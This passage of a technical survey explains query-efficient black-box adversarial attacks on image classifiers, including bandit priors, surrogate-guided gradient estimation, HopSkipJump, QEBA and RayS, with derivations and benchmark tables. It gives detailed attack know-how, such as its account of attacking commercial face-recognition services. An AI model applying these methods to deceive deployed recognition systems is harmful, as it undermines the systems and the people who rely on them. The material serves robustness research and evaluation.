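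The attack uses the time prior by keeping $v$ when the image changes. To use the image prior, it stores one value per tile and colour in $v$ and $u$, and enlarges them to image size before each query. Because of the scaling in step 1, the average update is proportional to the part of $g$ perpendicular to $v$, at least for small $\tau$. The updates therefore correct errors in the current guess and shrink as it improves. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, a multiplicative version of step 3 keeps every value of $v$ between −1 and 1.

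The table gives average queries per successful attack on Inception v3, with the failure rate in brackets. The attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries for each of 10,000 images. The "same images" columns include only images on which NES succeeded.

| Attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_\infty$, same images | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 (22.2%) | 1,735 | 2,938 (34.4%) | 2,938 |
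| Bandit, time prior | 1,781 (11.6%) | 1,214 | 2,690 (30.4%) | 2,421 |
| Bandit, both priors | **1,117 (4.6%)** | **703** | **1,858 (15.5%)** | **999** |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, on the images where NES succeeded, the time prior alone reduces the number of queries by 30%, and both priors together reduce it by 59%. The time prior's overall average shows no reduction because it includes harder images on which NES failed. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, most of the reduction comes from the image prior.

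The advantage is less consistent on other classifiers. On VGG-16 under the $\ell_2$ limit, the bandit attack with both priors used fewer queries on average than NES (594 versus 1,244) but failed on more images (17.2% versus 11.6%). Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the attack's settings on Inception v3 and did not adjust them for VGG-16.

### Sampling in a subspace

The image prior restricts the probes to a subspace, namely the images that have a single value per tile and colour. A general formula shows when such a restriction pays. Let the subspace have $n$ dimensions, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between $g$ and its projection onto the subspace. A probe inside the subspace responds only to the projection, so the estimator behaves as if the image had $n$ input values and the projection were its gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the projection is therefore about $\sqrt{q/(q+n-1)}$,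 and the cosine with the full gradient is

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+n-1}} .$$

A small $n$ reduces the noise, while a small $\rho$ means that the subspace misses most of the gradient. Sampling in the subspace beats sampling in the full space if

$$\rho>\sqrt{\frac{q+n-1}{q+d-1}} .$$

An ImageNet photograph has $d=150{,}528$ values, and using tiles of 8 × 8 pixels reduces these to $n=28\times28\times3=2{,}352$. With 100 directions, restricting the search to this subspace improves the estimate once $\rho$ exceeds 0.13. A random subspace of the same size has $\rho=\sqrt{n/d}=0.125$, which is too low to help, so the benefit depends on choosing a subspace that contains an unusually large share of the gradient.

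If $\rho$ were 0.5, the same 100 directions would give a cosine of 0.10 instead of 0.026, and matching that in the full space would take about 1,550 directions. But the cosine in the subspace cannot exceed $\rho$, however many queries the attacker makes, so the full space would be better beyond about 47,000 directions, which is more than most attackers could query.

An evaluator with the network's weights can measure $\rho$ directly. Averaging the slopes within each tile projects the gradient onto the space of tiled images, so the cosine that Ilyas and colleagues measured between tiled and original gradients is $\rho$. For their tiles on Inception v3, the break-even value of $\rho$ with 50 directions is 0.17. On CIFAR-10, where the images have only 32 × 32 pixels, tiling gave no gain in a later test of the bandit attack.

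### AutoZOOM's autoencoder

Tiles describe smooth patterns only crudely. The AutoZOOM attack instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network with an encoder that compresses an image to a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the code. Tu and colleagues trained theirs on unlabelled images that were neither in the classifier's training set nor among the images to be attacked. The attack searches over codes $z$ and adds the decoded pattern $D(z)$ to the image. Training takes no queries to the classifier, and the same decoder is used for every image.

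Tu and colleagues argue that a good perturbation often resembles the shape of the target class, which a decoder trained on natural images should be able to produce. But an autoencoder learns to reconstruct images, not gradients, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee a high $\rho$. The subspace formula also applies only approximately, because the decoder is nonlinear and the image changes produced by small changes to $z$ span a subspace that depends on the current value of $z$. Equally large changes to different parts of $z$ can also have very different effects on the image.

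AutoZOOM can also use a bilinear resizer, which enlarges a small pattern to image size. On ImageNet, attacks with the resizer took an average of 14,229 queries to first succeed, only 5% more than with the autoencoder. Most of the benefit there must come from using smooth, low-resolution patterns, whether or not they look like natural images. The autoencoder helped more on CIFAR-10. With the better of the tested settings for each method, it reached a fixed distortion in 346 queries on average, while the resizer took 835.

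Searching codes instead of pixels saved 35–40% of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 95% on ImageNet. This fits the formula, since AutoZOOM uses one direction at a time and the codes were 25%, 6.25% and 1.15% as large as the images, respectively. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the squared cosine, as in the guarantees for smooth convex functions, a 95% saving on ImageNet implies that $\rho$ is about 0.5. This is only a rough inference, because a classifier's loss is not convex.

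### Probing near a surrogate's gradient

A surrogate model gives the attacker a complete guess at the gradient without any queries to the target. The guess may be poor, so the question is how much weight it deserves. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues answered it for an estimator they call P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free method). Let $r$ be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ its cosine with $g$. If $\alpha$ is negative, the attacker reverses $r$. Every probe then combines $r$ with a fresh random unit vector $w$ perpendicular to it:

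$$u=\sqrt{\lambda}\,r+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w .$$

The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the probes are orthogonal to the surrogate's direction $r$, to 1, where they all equal $r$. At $\lambda=1/d$, the probes cover all directions equally.

The best weight follows from the average inner product with $g$ and the average squared length of the estimate. A unit probe has mean square $\lambda$ along $r$ and $k=(1-\lambda)/(d-1)$ along each perpendicular axis. For a gradient of length 1, the average inner product is therefore

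$$A=\lambda\alpha^2+k(1-\alpha^2).$$

The average estimate itself has squared length $B=\lambda^2\alpha^2+k^2(1-\alpha^2)$. Because each probe has length 1, a single-probe estimate has an average squared length of $A$. Averaging $q$ of them gives $(1-1/q)B+A/q$. After the best rescaling, the expected squared error is $1-R$, where

$$R(\lambda)=\frac{A^2}{(1-1/q)\,B+A/q} .$$

$R$ plays the part of a squared cosine. It equals $q/(q+d-1)$ at $\lambda=1/d$, as for ordinary random directions, and $\alpha^2$ at $\lambda=1$. Maximising it gives

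$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\alpha^2\le\dfrac{1}{d+2q-2}\\[2mm]\dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\,(\alpha^2(d+2q-2)-1)}{2\alpha^2dq-\alpha^4d(d+2q-2)-1}&\text{in between}\\[3mm]1&\text{if }\alpha^2\ge\dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2}.\end{cases}$$

For Inception v3 with 50 directions, the upper threshold is $\alpha^2=99/268{,}301$, or $\alpha\approx0.019$. P-RGF therefore relies entirely on the surrogate gradient even when it is at an angle of 88.9 degrees to the true gradient. The threshold is this low because the 50 queries alone would give a cosine of only 0.014.

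### Biased sampling or averaging

At that threshold, however, P-RGF discards a query estimate that still contains useful information. It does this because each measured slope contains a constant contribution from $r$, which the estimator also multiplies by the random vector $w$, adding noise.

Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*, avoid this by keeping the two apart. They make an ordinary random-direction estimate, scale it to length 1 and average it with the surrogate's gradient:

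$$\hat g=\mu\,r+(1-\mu)\,\hat g_{\mathrm{random}} .$$

If the random estimate has an expected cosine of $\beta\approx\sqrt{q/(q+d-1)}$, the best weight is

$$\mu^*=\frac{\alpha(1-\beta^2)}{\alpha(1-\beta^2)+(1-\alpha^2)\beta},$$

which for small cosines is close to $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The combined cosine is then about $\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2}$, by the same rule as for old and new estimates.

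The table compares the two methods for Inception v3 with 50 directions.

| Surrogate's cosine $\alpha$ | Best $\lambda$ | Cosine, biased sampling | Cosine, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0137 | 0.0137 |
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0138 | 0.0145 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0169 |
| 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.0159 | 0.0196 |
| 0.020 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0242 |
| 0.050 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0518 |

The best $\mu$ is always below 1, so with averaging, queries improve the estimate even past the threshold of 0.019, but the improvement may be too small to justify them. Dong and colleagues therefore skip the random directions when $\mu^*$ reaches 0.59, which happens when the surrogate is about 1.4 times as accurate as the queries would be. This is almost the same threshold as before, and skipping the queries there lowers the cosine by about 18% but saves 50 queries.

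Both methods require the attacker to estimate $\alpha$. One extra query along $r$ gives the slope $g\cdot r$, and dividing this by $\|g\|_2$ gives $\alpha$. To estimate $\|g\|_2$, the attacker measures the slopes along ten random unit directions. The squared slope along such a direction is $\|g\|_2^2/d$ on average, so multiplying the mean of the ten squared slopes by $d$ estimates $\|g\|_2^2$, which gives $\|g\|_2$ to within about 22%. The researchers repeat this estimate only every ten steps, because $\|g\|_2$ changes slowly. A step that uses the surrogate alone then takes about three queries instead of 53.

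### Results with a good and a poor surrogate

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 50 directions per step. The table gives average queries per success, with failure rates in brackets. The results for a fixed $\lambda$ come from the earlier paper by Cheng and colleagues. "Tiles" refers to probes of 50 × 50 values per colour.

| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
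|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,752 (4.5%) | 1,103 (1.3%) | 988 (1.6%) |
| Bandit, both priors | 874 (2.8%) | 278 (5.1%) | 512 (3.2%) |
| Random directions | 1,309 (2.3%) | 749 (0.2%) | 673 (0.4%) |
| Random directions, tiles | 910 (0.9%) | 372 (**0.0%**) | 429 (**0.3%**) |
| P-RGF, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1,119 (3.5%) | 710 (2.2%) | 635 (1.3%) |
| P-RGF, best $\lambda$ | 745 (1.9%) | 331 (0.4%) | 265 (0.4%) |
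| Averaging, best $\mu$ | 735 (2.1%) | 320 (0.3%) | 250 (0.5%) |
| Averaging, best $\mu$, tiles | **644 (0.8%)** | **239** (0.3%) | **240 (0.3%)** |

The surrogate reduced the number of queries by 43–61% but hardly changed the failure rate. On Inception v3, tiles reduced failures much more. All the failure rates are low partly because the $\ell_2$ limit was high. It was $\sqrt{0.001d}$, or 16.4 for Inception v3, about four times the value that Ilyas and colleagues called typical.

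Averaging was only slightly better than biased sampling here. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where attacks on a ResNet-50 took an average of 460 queries with ordinary random directions, 268 with biased sampling and 173 with averaging. All three methods had failure rates of about 0.1%.

A fixed weight of 0.5 failed more often than using no surrogate. The formula for $R$ explains why. If the surrogate's cosine is only 0.005, setting $\lambda=0.5$ gives an estimate with a cosine of 0.0057, less than half the cosine the same queries would give without the surrogate. A surrogate that starts out good can become this poor, because its gradient became less similar to the target's as the attack proceeded. The best $\lambda$ fell too, so an attack has to keep measuring $\alpha$.

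How much a surrogate helps against a defended classifier depends on the defence. When Cheng and colleagues attacked a classifier that randomises its input, the surrogate raised the success rate from 19.5% to 60.4%. Randomisation adds noise to every finite difference but not to the surrogate's gradient. Against a classifier that first passes images through a denoising network, the surrogate raised the success rate only from 50.3% to 51.4%. Using tiles without a surrogate raised it to 83.7%, so the gradient of the denoised classifier still had useful spatial structure.

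### Combining several surrogates

A surrogate works better when its architecture is similar to the target's. When the target was Inception v3, replacing the ResNet-152 surrogate with an Inception-v4 reduced P-RGF's average from 745 queries to 673, but when the target was ResNet-50, the same change raised the average from 265 to 386. An attacker who does not know the target's architecture can use several surrogates and choose between them based on the query results.

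Dong and colleagues turn the surrogates' gradients into mutually perpendicular unit vectors and measure the target's slope along each. The sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its slope, is the least-squares estimate of $g$ for these directions. With $M$ surrogates, this takes about $M$ queries.

On Inception v3, the attack needed an average of 592 queries when it gave the ResNet-152 and Inception-v4 surrogates equal weight, and 348 when it measured the weights. A third surrogate reduced the average to 198 and the median to 50, with 0.5% failures. Adding tiles then raised the average to 296. Tiles make the random directions more accurate, so the attack used the surrogates alone less often and made 50 queries in more of its steps.

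### Subspace Attack

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) combined surrogates with the bandit attack. The paper first tested whether a random subspace would be enough by restricting the bandit attack's directions to random subspaces of different sizes, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 2,000 queries. Failure rates and query counts barely changed above 500 dimensions, and 2,000 dimensions did about as well as the full 3,072. Yan and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack problem has a lower dimension than the image.

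The subspace formula predicts nearly the same result for a gradient with no structure. With 100 directions, it gives a cosine of 0.165 in a random subspace of 500 dimensions, 0.176 in one of 2,000 and 0.178 in the full space. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence about the classifier.

Subspaces spanned by surrogates' gradients did much better in the same test, with a higher $\rho$ than random subspaces of the same dimension and fewer failed attacks. Subspace Attack therefore replaces the random direction $u$ in the bandit attack with the gradient of a surrogate at the current image, choosing the surrogate at random at each step. Two queries then determine how far to move the guess $v$ along that gradient, and in which direction. Using one surrogate per step took 392 queries on average, about the same as the 389 for mixing all five, and much less computation.

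The gradients of five surrogates span at most five dimensions at any one image, and the attack can fail if $\rho$ is too low. Adding random vectors to the subspace did not help much. Yan and colleagues instead used dropout, which temporarily removes randomly chosen units from a network. Each removal changes the surrogate's gradient, so a single network can supply many plausible directions. They start by removing 5% of the units and raise this share by one percentage point per step to 50%, which widens the search if the attack does not succeed quickly.

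The table shows how dropout and the surrogates' training data affected the attack on a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images used to train the surrogates | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, not used by the target | 519 (9.6%) | 392 (0.3%) |
| 10,000, not used by the target | 239 (3.2%) | 212 (0.3%) |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 59 (1.4%) | 111 (0.2%) |

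Dropout reduced both failures and queries with the weakest surrogates, but with the strongest it nearly doubled the average number of queries because most of the exploration was unnecessary. Even surrogates trained on 2,000 images gave better results than the bandit attack without surrogates, which averaged 713 queries and failed on 1.2% of images.

On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained three small ResNets as surrogates on 75,000 images that had not been used to train the target networks. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05, the surrogates reduced the average number of queries on Inception v3 from 887 to 462 and the failure rate from 4.2% to 1.1%. The surrogates had received only ordinary training, but they also helped, though less, against an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. The average fell from 931 queries to 607 and the failure rate from 3.2%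 to 2.6%.

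## Estimating a gradient from predicted labels alone

The loss $L$ is again the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so an attacker who receives only the predicted label learns only the sign of $L$. If a photograph has $L=-0.9$, probes that change the loss by 0.001 all return the correct label, and the attacker can't tell which of them raised the loss. If it has $L=0$, the same probes return a wrong label when the loss rises and the correct label when it falls, so each query gives the sign of the slope in the direction probed.

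Label-only attacks therefore probe at the decision boundary, where $L=0$. The gradient $g$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the misclassified side. Unlike PGD, these attacks usually start with an image that the model already misclassifies and move it as close as possible to the original, so their results are distances rather than success rates within a fixed limit.

### HopSkipJump

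Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, turned this into an attack that estimates the gradient at the boundary. To find a starting image, they blend the original with more and more random noise until the label changes. If the attack has to produce a particular wrong label, they start from a photograph of that class. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Search the straight line between the misclassified image and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat until the remaining interval is tiny. Stop on the misclassified side, at a point $x$.
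2. Draw $q$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1 and query $x+hu_i$. Set $\phi_i=+1$ if the model misclassifies the probe and $\phi_i=-1$ if it does not.
3. Subtract the average score $\bar\phi$, which serves as a baseline, and average the directions:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{i=1}^{q}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)\,u_i .$$

4. Move along $\hat g$, or along its signs for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The first attempt has length $D/\sqrt t$, where $D$ is the distance to the original and $t$ the number of the current round. Halve the step until the model misclassifies the new image.

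The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt t$, so later estimates are more accurate.

Step 4 moves the image away from the boundary and often away from the original, but the next binary search brings it closer to the original than it was before the step. Suppose that the original lies at $(0,0)$, that the model misclassifies everything to the right of the vertical line through $(1,0)$, and that the attack has reached $(1,2)$, at a distance of 2.24 from the original. The gradient points right. A step of length 1 leads to $(2,2)$, and the line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at $(1,1)$, at a distance of 1.41. Progress stops at $(1,0)$, where the perturbation points along the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack converges to such a point, but only for a version that uses exact gradients.

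### The cost of losing magnitudes

The random-direction estimator gives steeper directions more weight when it uses scores, but weights all directions equally when it uses labels. For example, if $g=(9,3,3,1)$, the slopes along the probes $(1,-1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,-1)$ are 10 and 2. The score-based estimate is proportional to $(12,-12,8,8)$ and has a cosine of 0.51 with $g$. The label-based estimate is proportional to $(2,-2,0,0)$ and has a cosine of 0.42.

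The average loss of accuracy is easy to calculate if $x$ lies exactly on a locally flat boundary and $q$ is far below $d$. Let $a_i$ be the cosine between $u_i$ and $g$. In a high-dimensional space, $a_i$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the sum of $q$ signed directions has length $\sqrt q$. Each contributes $|a_i|$ along the gradient, which gives

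$$\cos_{\text{label}}\approx\frac{\sum|a_i|}{\sqrt q}\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt{\frac qd} .$$

With scores, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $\sqrt{q/d}$ for $q$ probes and $d$ input values. With labels alone, it is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times as large. This factor is the mean absolute value of a zero-mean normal variable divided by its root mean square. Because the cosine grows with $\sqrt q$, labels need $\pi/2\approx1.57$ times as many probes to match scores. Allowing for the overlap between independent directions, the label-based cosine becomes $\sqrt{q/(q+\pi d/2-1)}$. Labels are about as informative as scores would be for an image with 1.57 times as many input values.

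*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that agrees with this. For mutually perpendicular probes, the expected cosine approaches $c_d\sqrt{q/d}$ as $h$ approaches zero, where the constant $c_d$ lies between $2/\pi$ and 1. The paper's exact expression for $c_d$ approaches $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ as $d$ grows. For 100 probes on an ImageNet photograph, the cosine is about 0.02, compared with 0.026 when estimating from scores.

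### Missing the boundary

Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, and even a small error matters because random probes barely move the image along the gradient. On an ImageNet photograph, a probe of length $h$ typically moves the image by only $h/\sqrt d=h/388$ in that direction. If the image is much further than $h/388$ from the boundary, the network gives nearly all probes the same label.

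Let $k$ be the image's distance from the boundary divided by $h/\sqrt d$. The share of probes that cross back is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-k$. The table shows the cosine as a fraction of its score-based value, for a flat boundary and many probes. The last column shows how many label-only probes, with the baseline, match the accuracy of one score-based probe.

| $k$ | Probes that cross back | Relative cosine, no baseline | Relative cosine, with baseline | Probes needed |
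|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.48 | 0.66 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 69 |

The baseline helps because it gives the rare label more weight. With $k=2$ and no baseline, about 98 of 100 probes add their directions with the same sign, and the sum of these directions is mostly noise. Subtracting the average reduces the weight of each of these probes to about 0.05, while the two probes that cross back have a weight of almost 2.

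Chen and colleagues set $h=D/d$ and continue the binary search until the remaining interval is at most $D/d^{1.5}$, which keeps $k$ at or below 1. For an ImageNet photograph, the search takes 26 queries per round, on top of the 100 or more probes. The number of search queries grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

### Curvature and probe size

A longer probe makes $k$ smaller but increases the error from curvature. If the curvature is at most $M$, a probe of length $h$ in direction $u$ changes the loss by $h\,g\cdot u$, plus or minus at most $\tfrac12Mh^2$. The label can give the wrong sign whenever the second term is larger in magnitude than the first. This happens easily in high dimensions, where the slope is shallow in most directions.

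The theorem in *QEBA* gives a lower bound for this case. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of $\tfrac12Mh^2$ to the typical linear change, $h\|g\|_2/\sqrt d$. For large $d$, the bound guarantees a fraction $2e^{-\kappa^2/2}-1$ of the cosine for a flat boundary. This fraction is 76% at $\kappa=0.5$ and 21% at $\kappa=1$, and the bound guarantees nothing above $\kappa=1.18$. The bound assumes that curvature flips every sign it can, so the actual reduction in cosine should be smaller. Since $\kappa$ is proportional to $h\sqrt d$, the probe size $h$ has to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$ to keep the guarantee.

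The bound that Chen and colleagues derive is stricter. It concerns the systematic error that remains after averaging infinitely many probes, and guarantees a cosine of at least

$$1-\frac{9M^2h^2d^2}{8\|g\|_2^2}$$

between the average estimate and $g$. To keep this constant, $h$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/d$, which is why they chose $h=D/d$.

They also tested the probe size $h$ on a CIFAR-10 network by comparing estimates with the true gradient. Their reference size was ten times the formula's value, and they tried sizes from a hundredth of the reference to a hundred times it. The reference size gave the highest average cosine similarity to the true gradient. The baseline also improved the estimates, especially where $h$ was badly chosen.

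Such short probes are impractical on a service that accepts 8-bit images. For an ImageNet photograph with $D=10$, the formula gives a probe of length 0.00007, which changes each value by less than a millionth of its range. After rounding, only about five of the 150,528 values would differ. To change a typical value by half a level, the probe would need to be about ten thousand times as long. When Li and colleagues attacked commercial face-recognition services, they rounded every probe themselves and averaged the changes that remained after rounding. The averaged directions therefore match the images the service received, but this does not reduce the curvature error of longer probes.

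### HopSkipJump's results

The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original for 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. Boundary Attack is an earlier method that takes random steps near the boundary and keeps those that leave the image misclassified. Opt Attack measures how the distance to the boundary changes with direction.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
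|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt Attack | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | **9.75** | **2.30** | **0.84** |
| HopSkipJump, chosen wrong label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Boundary Attack discards the probes that return the correct label, while HopSkipJump uses them to estimate the gradient. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, just above the usual limit of 4/255, and 0.007 after 20,000. Producing a chosen wrong label was much harder, partly because the attack starts from an unrelated photograph and may get stuck far from the nearest boundary.

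Chen and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as comparable to white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. However, in that comparison HopSkipJump could produce any wrong label, while the white-box attacks had to produce a chosen one. When HopSkipJump also had to produce a chosen label, it was not comparable to them within 25,000 queries.

HopSkipJump does not need a usable loss gradient. On an MNIST network with defensive distillation, whose tiny loss gradients had made FGSM fail, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. Distillation flattens the loss away from the decision boundary, but the labels still change at the boundary. The experiments also included a classifier with no gradient, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that received pixels rounded to black or white. With the rounding threshold at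 half brightness, HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

Adversarial training resisted the attack much better. On an MNIST network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries at the same limit. An iterative attack with exact gradients succeeded on 7.4%, so the low rate can't be due to inaccurate label-based estimates.

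### Probing in a subspace

Restricting the probes to a subspace helps with labels for the same reason as with scores. If the subspace has $n$ dimensions and contains a share $\rho$ of the gradient's length, the expected cosine in the *QEBA* theorem becomes $c_n\rho\sqrt{q/n}$. Li and colleagues tried three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the ImageNet input:

- QEBA-S draws patterns of 56 × 56 pixels and enlarges them smoothly.
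- QEBA-F keeps only the low frequencies of a cosine transform, the kind that JPEG compression uses.
- QEBA-I uses the main directions of variation among 280,000 gradients from five other networks.

They measured $\rho=0.5$ and estimated the resulting cosine at about 0.06 for 100 probes. But their formula gives 0.04, which is still twice the cosine in the full space.

QEBA needed about half as many queries as HopSkipJump. The researchers tested both attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of starting and original photographs, and counted an attack as successful if the mean squared change per value was at most 0.001, an $\ell_2$ length of about 12. With 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 16%, 50% and 84% of pairs, and QEBA-S on 40%, 74% and 98%. Both used 100 probes per step, so we'd expect roughly half as many queries if each step's progress is proportional to the cosine.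 The three subspaces gave similar results, and a difference of two percentage points is one pair out of 50.

### Learned projections and the best scale

QEBA's subspaces are linear, so every probe is a weighted sum of fixed patterns. In *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed patterns with a neural network that turns a short random code into a probe. They trained it on gradients from five reference models so that its outputs resemble gradients, whereas AutoZOOM's decoder was trained on photographs. Their attack, NonLinear-BA, has three versions: one uses an ordinary autoencoder (AE), one uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds randomness to the codes, and one uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real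 examples.

The paper proves that, if the loss is curved, for any linear projection there is a nonlinear one that guarantees a higher cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients. The proof constructs this projection from the target's loss function, which a label-only attacker doesn't know, so it doesn't show that a trained network will find the projection. The researchers describe an efficient search with guarantees as an open problem.

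On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the target network had to decide whether a mouth was slightly open. The GAN version needed a few hundred queries to reduce the mean squared change to 0.0001, while the other projections needed more than a thousand and HopSkipJump more than 10,000. On datasets with more complex gradients, the GAN version soon stopped improving. The researchers suspect unstable GAN training, but a projection that misses most of the gradient would have the same effect.

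In *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) studied how large the patterns should be. Going from 56 × 56 to 28 × 28 pixels reduces $n$ to a quarter, which improves the cosine as long as $\rho$ falls by less than half. Their attack, PSBA, starts with 7 × 7 patterns from a GAN and doubles their side length until the results on ten test pairs get worse. For a ResNet-18, this procedure selected 28 × 28 on all four datasets. The result is less surprising for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the researchers had enlarged those images to 224 × 224 from 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 respectively, so larger patterns had no real detail to match.

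They also found that their GAN's probes tend to have a larger component along the true gradient than along other directions in the same subspace. This improves the estimate in the same way as biasing probes towards a surrogate's gradient.

The table shows their success rates against a ResNet-18. The permitted mean squared change was 0.01 on ImageNet (typically 25 brightness levels out of 255) and 0.0001 on CelebA (about 2.5 levels).

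| Attack | ImageNet, 2,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 | ImageNet, 10,000 | CelebA, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 24% | 74% | 96% | 20% |
| Sign-OPT | 6% | 54% | 76% | 2% |
| QEBA-S | **54%** | 90% | **100%** | 80% |
| NonLinear-BA, AE | 44% | 84% | 94% | 20% |
| NonLinear-BA, VAE | 28% | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| PSBA | **54%** | **92%** | 98% | **90%** |

On ImageNet, PSBA was no better than smoothly enlarged noise, although it required training a GAN on 500,000 gradients. Choosing the scale with ten pairs and ten steps of 100 probes also takes at least 10,000 queries per scale, or 40,000 to try four scales and settle on the third. An attacker targeting one image would do better with QEBA-S, but one targeting thousands can spread this preparation across them.

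The success rates are not entirely consistent. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's rate is 40% at 3,000 queries but 22% at 5,000, although more queries should not make an attack worse. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

### A different kind of adversarial example

Using a subspace also affects which adversarial examples an attack finds. In *Less is More*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues distinguish examples by their distance from the data manifold, the small region of the input space that contains natural-looking images. Examples far from the manifold typically contain unnatural, fine-grained noise, while those on or near it could plausibly have come from the data, so the model's mistakes on them are ordinary generalisation errors.

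They ran HopSkipJump and other label-only attacks with smoothly enlarged, low-resolution probes. Success rates for attacks such as HopSkipJump doubled. The resulting images were also up to ten times closer to the manifold by their measure, whether or not the target model was robust. Nobody can calculate the distance to the true manifold, so they estimated it with two standard measures of image similarity based on neural network features.

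Their explanation is that gradient estimates leak information about the manifold and can leak more when the dimension is lower. As they acknowledge, the supporting theorem only gives an upper bound on the leakage and does not guarantee that more information leaks in lower dimensions. A simpler explanation is that probes made of smooth patterns add up to a smooth perturbation, which looks more natural than pixel noise even if the labels carry no information about the manifold.

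An evaluator who tests a model only with low-resolution probes may miss weaknesses to fine-grained noise, and one who uses only full-resolution probes may run out of queries before finding weaknesses to smooth perturbations. It makes sense to run both and report the results separately.

### Searching over rays

Another family of attacks searches over directions from the original image instead of following the boundary from point to point. For a unit direction $v$, let $\mathrm{dist}(v)$ be the distance at which the label first changes. This is a real number that changes smoothly with $v$ where the boundary is smooth, and the attacker can measure it by binary search using labels alone.

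On a flat boundary, $\mathrm{dist}(v)=\epsilon^*/\cos(v,g)$, where $\epsilon^*$ is again the distance along the true gradient, so the shortest ray points along $g$.

Opt Attack estimates the gradient of $\mathrm{dist}(v)$ from finite differences, each of which requires a new binary search that can easily take ten or more queries. Its successor, Sign-OPT, checks only whether the boundary is closer in a slightly different direction. It moves the current distance along the new direction and queries the model once. If the model misclassifies that image, the boundary is closer. Sign-OPT then averages the random directions, weighted by these signs, as HopSkipJump does. Using only the signs requires 1.57 times as many directions, but far fewer queries than measuring each distance by binary search.

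Sign-OPT thus estimates the gradient of the distance instead of the loss. On a flat boundary, $\mathrm{dist}(v)$ falls fastest along the part of $g$ perpendicular to $v$, so Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both provide information about $g$. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, however, Sign-OPT needed more queries than HopSkipJump to reach the same success rate on ImageNet.

RayS, an attack designed for $\ell_\infty$ limits, does not estimate a gradient. Like SignHunter, it changes every pixel by the same amount and flips the signs of whole blocks, but it keeps a flip if the boundary gets closer. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two gradient-based attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18. They allowed up to 10,000 queries and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives the average number of queries, with failure rates in brackets.

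| Attack | $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 | $\ell_2$ limit of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,783 (12%) | 2,208 (8%) |
| RayS | **529 (0%)** | 1,798 (17%) |
| PSBA | 597 (1%) | **1,152 (4%)** |

RayS was best under the $\ell_\infty$ limit it was designed for, but failed more often than the others under the $\ell_2$ limit, where changing every pixel by the same amount is wasteful. It was also unsuited to producing a chosen wrong label. The version the researchers adapted for this succeeded on 2% of images at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, compared with 96% for PSBA.

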